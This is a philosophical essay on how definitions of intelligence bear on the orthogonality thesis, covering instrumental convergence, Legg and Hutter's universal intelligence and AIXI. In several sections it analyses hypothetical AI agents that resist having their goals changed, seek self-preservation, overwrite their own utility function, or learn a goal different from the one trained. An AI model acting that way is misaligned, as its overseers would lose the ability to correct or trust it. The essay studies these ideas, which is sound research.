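# Whether goal-relative definitions of intelligence support or undermine the orthogonality thesis

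## The orthogonality thesis and the two readings of a success criterion

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Its standard statement is in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a machine much cleverer than people will be kind, curious or fond of art merely because it is clever.

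Whether the orthogonality thesis is true depends partly on what "intelligence" means. To call a system intelligent is to say that it does well at something by some standard, or success criterion. A chess player does well by winning, and a weather forecaster by being right. A definition of intelligence can leave the criterion open, so that any goal may fill it, or fix it as one thing, such as true belief or accurate prediction. An open criterion seems to favour the thesis, while a fixed one might undermine it if intelligent agents come to want what the definition measures.

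### What the thesis claims

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it serves another goal. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an artificial agent whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Such an agent would want steel, electricity and factories, but it would lose interest in a steel mill if it learned that the mill no longer helped to make paperclips. No comparable discovery could make it lose interest in paperclips, because it doesn't want them for the sake of anything else. It chooses between mills using instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are.

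Bostrom's other examples are an agent that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates the decimals of pi forever. He chose them to counter the habit of judging the range of possible minds by the range of human minds, which he takes to be a small, tight cluster in a much larger space. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

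The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives. An agent also needs enough processing power to connect a goal to its decisions before it makes sense to say that it has the goal. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these exceptions as minor, but the last one shows that intelligence and a goal can be compatible at a given moment and still not last together. An argument that some combination is unstable is therefore weaker than an argument that it is impossible.

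The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how probable they are. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent (one far beyond human ability) an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. Later writers often overlook these limits. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) explains the thesis and then concludes that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". That is a forecast about what AI development will produce, and a claim about what is possible cannot support it. If real AI systems reliably turned out to have decent goals, that would be evidence against the forecast but not against Bostrom's thesis.

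### Why Bostrom chose a thin sense of "intelligence"

Bostrom used the word "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers think rationality requires reasonable aims. His example comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as anybody would. But when planning ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, a preference Parfit thought irrational.

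Bostrom takes no side on that. He claims only that the hedonist need not be unintelligent. The hedonist's means-ends reasoning can be impeccable even if he fails to respond to some objective reason to avoid agony. He can find a good surgeon, book the painful operation for the right day and work out which train to catch.

The example is less tidy when we consider the man's whole week. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, considers a reading discussed by the philosopher Sharon Street, in which his preferences flip at midnight and he bitterly regrets the appointment. Street observed that his earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, with the earlier ones scheming to make sure the Tuesday self goes through with it. Each self plans well, but the man as a whole keeps thwarting himself. So the example shows most clearly that someone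 can have an odd preference and plan well at a single time.

Bostrom argues the same way about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, an agent might be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. One could object that if intelligence just means skill in pursuing any goal, its independence from goals seems to follow from the definition. Bostrom defends this thin notion on practical grounds. It is the relevant one for working out what a system would do, since a system may be powerful even if it fails a philosopher's test of reason. That is a good reason to use the word "intelligence" his way, but it leaves open whether a mind can in fact become very good at prediction and planning without acquiring particular concerns.

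Bostrom also denies that the thesis depends on David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that a belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. Hume's theory, if true, would defeat the objection that a highly intelligent agent would form certain beliefs about what is good and that these beliefs would motivate it to act accordingly. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produce. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. Or its design might be so alien that it pursues a goal without having anything that corresponds to beliefs or desires. The second possibility seems the weakest, because an agent that excels at finding out what is true would presumably also discover any moral truths within reach, unless doing so requires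 a special faculty that it lacks.

### Shared means, and the protection of goals

Bostrom paired orthogonality with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. He listed self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from change, better cognition, better technology and more resources. A paperclip maximizer and an agent that calculates pi can both use energy, and neither can pursue its goal once it is switched off. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as having exactly 32 paperclips, could keep using resources to check its count if it had no better use for them.

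*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) distinguishes Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The first can be true without the second. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) makes the same point with the example of being a billionaire, which would be useful, though trying to become one may not be worth the time. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) adds that the instrumental convergence argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

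Gallow then tested the claim with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, and represented her desires by a function that assigns a number to every way the world could be. He supposed that the numbers were drawn at random and asked which choices would probably be rational for her. He found no general tendency towards survival, resources, technology or better cognition. He did find that she would tend to favour acts that leave less to chance or allow more choices later, and to keep her own desires. How much these results matter for the danger from AI is a separate dispute. The tendency to keep one's desires bears directly on orthogonality, because it affects whether an intelligent agent could come to have a different final goal through thinking or learning.

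If somebody offered to change the paperclip maximizer's code to give it the goal of making postage stamps instead, it would have an instrumental reason to refuse. Its future self would make stamps, so there would be fewer paperclips, which is a worse outcome by its current goal. This reasoning applies only to final goals, because any sensible agent changes its instrumental goals when it learns something new.

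Gallow's calculation shows where the bias comes from. Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. The possible outcomes are therefore *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If she keeps her desires, she can choose whichever of the first two she prefers, so she changes them only if she prefers the third to both. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each has the same chance of being highest, so the probability that she keeps her desires is two in three, well short of certainty.

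Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what the argument assumes. Their agent has a utility function *u*, which scores each history of its actions and observations, and it discounts later scores by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If the agent can rewrite *u*, there are two ways to value a future:

$$\sum_{k} \gamma^{k}\,u_{\text{now}}(h_k) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{k} \gamma^{k}\,u_{k}(h_k)$$

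Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $u_{\text{now}}$ is the agent's current utility function, and $u_k$ is its utility function at step $k$. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1, the highest possible score, whatever happens on the board. An agent that values the future by the right-hand sum makes the replacement and gives up chess. An agent that uses the left-hand sum refuses, provided that it foresees how its altered self would play. Without that foresight, it has no reason to avoid the change. Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent uses the left-hand sum and foresees how self-modification would affect its later behavior, every optimal policy leaves its goals essentially unchanged. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had earlier established that at least one optimal policy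 does so.

The theorem is conditional, and philosophers now dispute the condition. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. Anyone who calls her irrational must therefore say when she was irrational. A critic in the forum discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers that she was irrational when she left the button alone, since she still wanted a blue wall and knowingly chose something that would prevent it. Southan replied there that she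 may treat the failure as irrelevant in a future where she no longer has the goal.

The critic has the stronger argument about any agent that wants the wall to be blue, as opposed to wanting its goals satisfied whatever they are. But the mathematics does not show that an agent must judge the future by its present goal just because it is intelligent. Southan also allowed in the same exchange that an AI might protect its goals for other reasons, such as the way people build it. Bostrom listed cases in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose, such as to make its promises credible, to please or frustrate those who care what its goals are, to become more compassionate if it wants to be, or to free the storage used by a goal that will hardly ever matter. People who decide to have a child often expect to come to value it for its own sake, even if they do not much like children beforehand.

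### An open or a fixed criterion

On the open reading, any goal can serve as the success criterion in a definition of intelligence. The best-known example is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which the review by Everitt, Lea and Hutter places directly before the orthogonality thesis. The definition fits the thesis well, and the open reading removes the objection that an agent with a silly goal is unintelligent by definition. But a definition of "mammal" that leaves out size does not show that a mammal could be as large as a mountain, and the open reading likewise does not show that an agent could exist at nearly every point of Bostrom's graph.

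On the fixed reading, one criterion is part of intelligence itself. Candidates include truth, prediction, compression (describing data in as few symbols as possible) and biological fitness (success at survival and reproduction). This reading is partly compatible with Bostrom's view, since his own thin sense of intelligence includes skill at prediction. A paperclip maximizer that kept mispredicting the price of steel would make fewer paperclips, so it would want accurate predictions for the sake of paperclips. The fixed reading threatens the thesis only with the further claim that an agent that does well by a criterion will want what the criterion measures as a final goal.

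That step is easy to take without noticing because people use the word "goal" for three different things. The first is the standard by which an observer scores a system. The second is the criterion that shaped the system, such as fitness in evolution or, in machine learning, the training criterion, which is the score a learning process uses to select or adjust a system. The third is the goal that the system itself pursues, if it pursues any.

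*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses a bottle cap to distinguish the criterion that shapes a system from a goal the system has. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in. The cap does this well but has no goal, since nothing inside it performs a search. A trained neural network may be like the cap, or it may perform a search of its own, in which case there is a second objective. The paper imagines an agent that learns to run mazes and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so the agent could have learned to seek either doors or red things and would get a perfect training score either way. A maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors would reveal which it had learned. After training ends, the reward no longer affects the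 agent's behavior, which depends instead on what it learned to seek.

Hubinger and colleagues offer human beings as a rough parallel. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet few people care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. They warn that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny, but it does show that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce agents that want others.

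An observer also cannot infer a system's goal from good performance alone, because one can describe any object as if it pursued a goal. Even a brick could be said to have the objective of behaving exactly like a brick. A high score on a prediction test is evidence that a system predicts well, but determining what it wants, if anything, requires other evidence.

### Three routes from criterion to goal

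A fixed criterion could reach an agent's final goals by definition, by reasoning or by selection.

If the success criterion includes having the right goal, an agent without that goal is by definition not intelligent. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) states that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom, but it distinguishes the two, holding that intelligence performs optimization and wisdom governs it. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard and other critics are less willing to separate intelligence from wisdom. They have objected that a machine that equated happiness with smiley faces, and filled the universe with them, could hardly be called intelligent. They may be right, but withholding the word would not make the machine less capable, and Bostrom could restate his thesis in terms of "skill at prediction and planning" without loss.

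The route by reasoning is more ambitious. On this route, an agent may start with any goal, and thinking well leads it to adopt a final goal such as truth or the moral good. This requires that beliefs can motivate, which Hume denied, and that the new motive outweighs the old ones. Goal preservation is another obstacle, because a paperclip maximizer that foresaw that it would come to value truth for its own sake would have a reason to stop thinking about the subject. An agent that did not foresee the change would not be protected in this way.

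Selection works earlier, while evolution or training is still forming the agent. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that natural selection has equipped organisms with inner stand-ins for itself, which he calls vicarious selectors after the psychologist Donald Campbell. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, before the poison can kill it. Knowledge and values develop together in such an organism. Large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn to predict human text, so Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He says a language model asked for a plan to maximize paperclip production would never propose human flesh as raw material.

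Taken as a description of language models, this does not refute Bostrom's claim about possible agents. Heylighen makes a deeper argument that a planner testing every option against a single detached goal would face more combinations than any physical computer could search, so a workable intelligence needs many built-in values to determine what is relevant. If that is right, a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer may be impossible to build. The argument is strong against a planner that checks every option, but weaker against one that has learned good shortcuts and uses them to pursue a single goal.

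Gallow raises and then sets aside a simpler version of the same worry, which is that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want something picked at random from all possible desires. Heylighen's case also differs from this one, because the language models he describes are trained to predict text, and the values he finds in them are those of the people who wrote it.

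## What existing definitions of intelligence count as success

Both readings of the success criterion assume that every definition of intelligence includes such a criterion. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) argues for something close to this. It allows that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any objective, or might have no desire to use its intelligence on the world. But nobody could then observe the agent's intelligence, and it would have no practical consequences. The paper concerns the kind of intelligence that appears only when an agent actively pursues an objective.

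That argument is about what we can observe, so it doesn't show that an agent without a goal lacks intelligence. It is also about the agent's own goal, whereas a definition needs a standard that an observer can use to judge the agent. A program that compresses files has no goal, yet one such program can clearly be better than another. So something may be intelligent without having a goal, even if intelligence can't be defined without a standard.

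### Definitions that seem to have no criterion

Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026). In *Universal Intelligence* they quote ten, mostly from psychologists, and find a shared idea of succeeding or "profiting" in dealing with an environment, which implies some kind of goal. They sum this up by defining intelligence in terms of achieving goals in many environments.

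Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions for taking a similar view, so the sample is not neutral. The definitions also differ in which goals they allow. Robert Sternberg defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, whether that is good grades or a career in basketball. S. S. Colvin defines it as the ability to adjust to one's environment, which would count against a dissident who refuses to adjust, even if she is good at getting what she wants.

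Other definitions in the paper don't mention success but still rely on some standard of it. Lewis Terman called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking, by which he presumably meant thinking well. V. A. C. Henmon called it the capacity for knowledge, together with the knowledge possessed. Legg and Hutter ask whether this would make a library intelligent, and they reply that the knowledge must be usable for some purpose. Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, and such tests rely on an answer key. Psychologists also validate the tests by checking that the scores predict things people value, such as success at school, as François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Even the list of abilities that 52 experts signed contains words such as "solve" and "comprehend", which already mean getting something right.

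So the premise holds if "success" means only that there are better and worse ways to do the thing, and not necessarily that events turn out well. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. He hands you the note if you answer "yes" and keeps it if you answer "no". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is answering "yes", but the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A dim player who hasn't seen the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what is likely to succeed given what one knows.

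### Nine definitions and a swap test

One way to tell an open criterion from a fixed one is to replace it with its opposite and see whether the result still describes intelligence. In a game from Legg and Hutter, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the player instead keeps the coins only when the guess is wrong, the best guess is zero or two heads, each of which is wrong three times in four. The reversed game still makes sense and requires the same knowledge of the coins. But no one would define intelligence as skill at having false beliefs about the coins, because a player with false beliefs would tend to do badly at both games.

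Even open definitions must count achieving an agent's objective as better than failing, whatever that objective is. It would be absurd to call an agent more intelligent the more often it fails at what it is trying to do.

John McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, and reserves "beneficial" for machines whose actions we can expect to achieve *our* objectives. Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. He counts changing the environment to suit the agent's desires as adaptation, and he means the effort to adapt more than the outcome. In a survey by Monett and Lewis, 56% of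 respondents agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing from one situation to another. The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter founded in 2006, rewards people for compressing an extract from Wikipedia into a smaller file than anyone has managed before. The contest implies a definition of intelligence because its premise is that compressing such text well requires understanding. Anne Anastasi's definition, another of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's paper, is the combination of abilities a person needs to survive and advance within a particular culture.

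Two recent proposals are meant to compare people with machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper splits this into ten abilities worth 10% each and adapts tests made for people, with questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 and got no points for storing long-term memories. Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

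| Definition | What counts as success | Who sets the criterion | Open or fixed | Does the opposite make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Achieving goals in the world | The agent | Open | Yes, an agent can have the opposite goal |
| Russell | Achieving the machine's objectives | The machine, or the designer who gives it objectives | Open | Yes, for the same reason |
| Legg and Hutter | Collecting reward in many environments | The tester, who decides what earns reward | Open as to what earns reward | Yes, if the opposite behavior earns the reward |
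| Wang | Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources | The environment and the agent's desires | Mixed | Yes for the desires, no for adapting |
| Chollet | Learning new tasks efficiently | The evaluator, who chooses and weights the tasks | Mixed | Yes for the tasks, no for efficiency |
| Hutter Prize | Producing the smallest file | The designer of the contest | Fixed | No, anyone can make a file longer |
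| Anastasi | Surviving and advancing in a culture | The culture, or natural selection in biological versions | Fixed | No, dying early takes little skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching an educated adult on ten abilities | The designers of the tests | Fixed | No, wrong answers would count as ability |
| Chen | Predicting accurately and benefiting from it | The facts for prediction, the agent for benefit | Mixed | Yes for the benefit, no for prediction |

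Legg and Hutter's definition is less open about goals than it looks, because it gives every agent the same goal of maximizing reward. They wanted a goal that a tester could give to any agent. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words doesn't work well even with a dog, so they added a reward signal. They describe the resulting goal as fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broad one, like that of a dog that always wants treats but will learn whichever trick earns them.

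The tests vary in what the tester rewards, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns what the agent wants. A paperclip maximizer that saw no use for the reward would score badly. Chen raises the same problem about the marshmallow experiment, in which children get more marshmallows if they wait. A child who doesn't like marshmallows has no reason to wait, so we can learn little about her intelligence from her result. Legg and Hutter themselves warn that tests based on reward mix up solving a task with learning what the task is.

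The mixed definitions let the task or the benefit vary but keep the standard of success fixed. Chollet lets the evaluator assign a value to skill at each task, and calls this the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition. Someone measuring humanlike intelligence would give no value to tasks that play no part in human life. But under his definition, learning with less practice is better whatever the task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that any definition in terms of learning or adapting implicitly measures the speed of adaptation to new tasks. This fixed standard poses little threat to orthogonality, because an agent can learn quickly without caring about learning. Chollet states that he does not try to model why a system should pursue a high score.

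Chen's paper shows how hard it is to keep a criterion fixed throughout. Chen assesses six existing definitions by how well they match ordinary usage and how exact, fruitful and simple they are. Prediction does well but isn't enough, because weather forecasting systems predict and most people don't call them intelligent. Prediction also doesn't account for the difference between two people who may both foresee rain when only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit, which depends on thinking of possible actions and assigning values to the situations they lead to. The values are the agent's own, so a person who sacrifices herself for her family can count as acting intelligently.

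With this addition, Chen's definition would seem to count a machine as intelligent if it valued paperclips above itself, predicted well and acted on its predictions. Chen doesn't draw this consequence, and he objects to defining intelligence as reward maximization partly because a paperclip maximizer, which ignores everything except its reward, doesn't fit the ordinary concept of intelligence. To exclude the machine, he would have to restrict what may count as a benefit, and the example of the self-sacrificing parent makes that difficult.

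Survival is also a poor criterion. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Chen adds tardigrades, tiny animals that can withstand freezing and high pressure. A parent who sacrifices herself would also score lower on a purely biological criterion, even if she planned the sacrifice with great skill.

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues hardly addresses what a system wants. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that it excludes autonomous agency and does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a system with no goals of its own could score 100%, and so could a system with terrible goals, as long as it had some reason to answer the questions.

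### Open-ended intelligence

*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) is the most determined attempt to define intelligence without goals. Weinbaum and Veitas object that Legg and Hutter start too late, with an agent, an environment, a boundary between them and a goal already in place. A goal is a problem to be solved, and in their view general intelligence starts earlier, with the formation of problems. A universal goal that covered all others would not help, because any action that served one part of it would defeat another.

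They locate intelligence instead in "individuation", the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term for the process by which individuals come into being. One of their examples is a crowd of people who speak different languages. People keep talking to those they understand and give up on the rest, so an unplanned pattern of contacts develops. Another is a market in which buyers and sellers haggle at many stalls until word gets around and prices converge. Their main example is evolution, which has produced organisms that look like solutions to problems no one had posed. They think values also arise from this process rather than existing beforehand to guide it.

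But Weinbaum and Veitas still distinguish more intelligence from less. Their proposed measure combines two quantities. One is integration, which is how strongly the members of a group affect one another:

$$I(P)=\sum_i H(p_i)-H(P)$$

Here $H(p_i)$ is the uncertainty about the state of one member, and $H(P)$ is the uncertainty about the state of the whole group. If the members behave independently, the two terms are equal and integration is zero. The other quantity, operational complexity, is meant to measure how many distinct behaviors the group can show. A group whose members all do the same thing has high integration but little variety, while a group whose members act independently is, in the paper's word, "stupid". An intelligent group falls between these extremes, with members that coordinate but remain distinct.

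Weinbaum and Veitas don't specify how to combine the two quantities, and they call measurement an open problem. They also say that a group of independent members has the highest operational complexity, but the formula in their appendix averages the information that parts of the group share, so it gives such a group a value of zero.

Even so, the swap test clearly shows that their success criterion, coordination, is fixed. A process that steadily turned coordinated groups into unrelated noise would be the opposite of what they call intelligence. They do give disintegration a role when it clears the way for something that explains more, as when scientists abandon a theory for a better one.

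Coordination differs from other criteria of success in that nothing has to pursue it, as the examples of evolution and the crowd show. Weinbaum and Veitas have removed the goal and kept the criterion, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than readers might expect from their criticism of goals. They acknowledge that they do not break radically with the idea of intelligence as problem solving, and they offer their account as a complement to Legg and Hutter's.

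Weinbaum and Veitas's account suggests that abilities and values form together, much as Heylighen argues about organisms. This matters for how an agent could come to have a strange goal. But it doesn't rule out an agent that already has one, such as a finished paperclip maximizer, because they also hold that values can settle, resist change and become part of an individual's identity.

### What a definition can settle

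Under the open definitions, an agent can without contradiction be highly intelligent at making paperclips or at preventing anyone from making them, but this does not show that both agents could exist. Chollet describes a case where human ability did not carry over when the goal was reversed. People quickly come close to the best answer when looking for the shortest round trip through a small number of points, but when looking for the longest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to pick the farthest point each time. Both count as valid tasks under his definition. He attributes the difference to human reliance on perceptual strategies that evolved for navigation.

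This is only weak evidence against the orthogonality thesis. Finding a long route is the aim of a puzzle, not somebody's final goal, and a person who cared only about long routes could learn the simple rule or write a program. But the case shows that a skill can depend on whether the goal is to maximize or minimize something, even when the definition of intelligence treats both goals the same.

Chollet also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem does not rule out an agent that could pursue any goal with high intelligence, because it gives every conceivable problem equal weight, and Chollet notes that the problems of practical relevance in our universe are not uniformly distributed. Moreover, the orthogonality thesis requires only that for more or less any goal there could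 be some agent that is good at pursuing it, not that one agent could be good at everything.

A paperclip maximizer could satisfy most of the fixed definitions as a means to making paperclips, so these definitions threaten the thesis less than they might seem to. For instance, it could win the Hutter Prize and spend the money on steel for paperclips. None of the nine definitions specifies what an intelligent system must want for its own sake. A definition that required a system to love truth or care about people for their own sake could exclude the maximizer.

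As with Hibbard's smiley-face machine, the exclusion would change only what the system is called. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in holding that a definition of this kind can be more or less satisfactory for science, but that it makes little sense to call it right or wrong. Carnap's example was "fish", which in everyday use covered whales and dolphins until zoologists adopted a narrower concept, without any change in the animals themselves. Chollet's definition similarly reclassifies machines. He counts a training algorithm for games as an intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one game as a "skill program". By this definition, a finished program that ran paperclip factories superbly would have skill but not intelligence.

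Zoologists narrowed the concept because of discoveries they had made about the animals. Researchers might likewise discover that every highly capable agent comes to value truth for its own sake, and then write this into the definition of intelligence. Such a discovery would be strong evidence against the orthogonality thesis, and equally strong if nobody changed the definition.

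## Formal results when the goal is left open

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition into a formula called universal intelligence. An agent's score is its expected reward, summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The formula leaves open what earns the reward, so it looks like the natural mathematical form of the open reading. But it is hard to apply to many of the agents the orthogonality thesis is about, because an agent with no use for reward scores badly.

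### The formula and its ideal agent

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The environment might be a game of chess, or a playground slide where climbing pays nothing and sliding down pays well. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, so even a person pushing buttons on a keyboard would count. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

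$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that π can expect in μ. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string generally has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the formula assumes a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program.

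There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low universal intelligence, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

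AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, assigns higher probability to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

In this framework, the environment determines the goal. Chess that rewards winning and chess that rewards losing are different environments, and an agent can do well in both only by finding out which result is rewarded and then aiming for it. Universal intelligence therefore ranks agents by how well they pursue whatever reward the environment provides.

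### Scoring a paperclip maximizer

Suppose there are only three environments. A reward-follower, which wants only reward, earns 0.8 in each. A skilled agent that wants only paperclips earns very little in two of them, because it spends its time there looking for wire.

| What the environment pays for | Weight | Reward-follower earns | Paperclip agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a board game | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
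| Sorting parcels | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Making paperclips | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.70 | 0.1875 |

The paperclip agent's total is 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.1125 = 0.1875, little more than a quarter of the reward-follower's, even though it does better in the one environment that rewards paperclips. We can't tell from the score whether the agent is unable to sort parcels or doesn't care about them.

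We could instead score each agent by its own goal. If the paperclip agent makes 90% of the paperclips that anyone could make in each environment, its total is 0.9 × 7/8, or about 0.79, and it now scores higher than the reward-follower. But success at one's own goal is a poor guide to intelligence, because some goals are very easy. Legg and Hutter describe a complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is as good as any other strategy. Similarly, an agent whose only final goal was for the Moon to stay in orbit would succeed by doing nothing.

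Bostrom's thin sense of intelligence is closer to an agent's capacity to succeed at any goal it might be given. The paperclip agent might have a lot of this capacity. If a factory owner promised it a ton of steel for every thousand parcels it sorted, it would presumably learn to sort parcels. Universal intelligence measures this capacity only in agents that want the reward or have a use for it.

An observer could get round this by offering the agent things it does want, as the factory owner does. Asking instead how well the agent would do if its final goal were to sort parcels assumes that we could change the goal without changing the agent's abilities, which is very close to what the orthogonality thesis asserts.

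### Comparing success across goals

To say that two agents have the same intelligence but different goals, we need a scale that compares success at one goal with success at another. It isn't obvious, for example, how many paperclips are worth a correct digit of pi. The agents' own utility functions don't provide this scale, because doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change what the agent chooses. Comparing each result with the best possible one doesn't help much either, because an agent whose goal is for the Moon to stay in orbit can achieve a perfect result with no skill. The scale has to cover many goals, and somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets.

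An intelligence measure can fail to distinguish between agents if it weights all environments equally. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves a version of the No Free Lunch theorem for agents. It considers environments that have a finite number of states and never return to a state they have left. If all environments with the same number of states get equal weight, every agent has exactly the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. This is because each environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state has a counterpart that is identical except that it gives 0. An agent can't tell the two apart before it takes that action, so it behaves the same way in both, and it never gets to try again. The reward it gains in one is therefore offset by the reward it misses in the other.

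Hibbard's paired environments differ only in what they reward, so his proof applies to goals as well as to worlds. If every possible way of assigning rewards counts equally, no agent is better than any other. Agents in Hibbard's model have to discover what is rewarded as they go, whereas a paperclip maximizer knows its goal from the start. It could therefore still be much better than a random agent at making paperclips if its world has laws it can learn. Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must favour environments where agents can predict the future from the past.

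Universal intelligence favours some environments over others, and the reference machine determines which. Hibbard showed that for any environment, some reference machine gives it a weight of 1/2 and gives all the others an arbitrarily small combined weight. Suppose such a machine gives the paperclip environment a weight of 1/2 and the other two 1/128 each. This change of machine alone reverses the agents' ranking, with the paperclip agent scoring about 0.45 and the reward-follower about 0.41.

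*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of reference machine can make an enormous difference to an agent that acts. The choice matters less for an agent that only predicts, because changing the machine alters the Kolmogorov complexity of a string by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the machines. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some arbitrary policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it, which they call "hell". An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy as long as the rewards stay reasonably high, so it never tries anything else and never learns that there is no hell.

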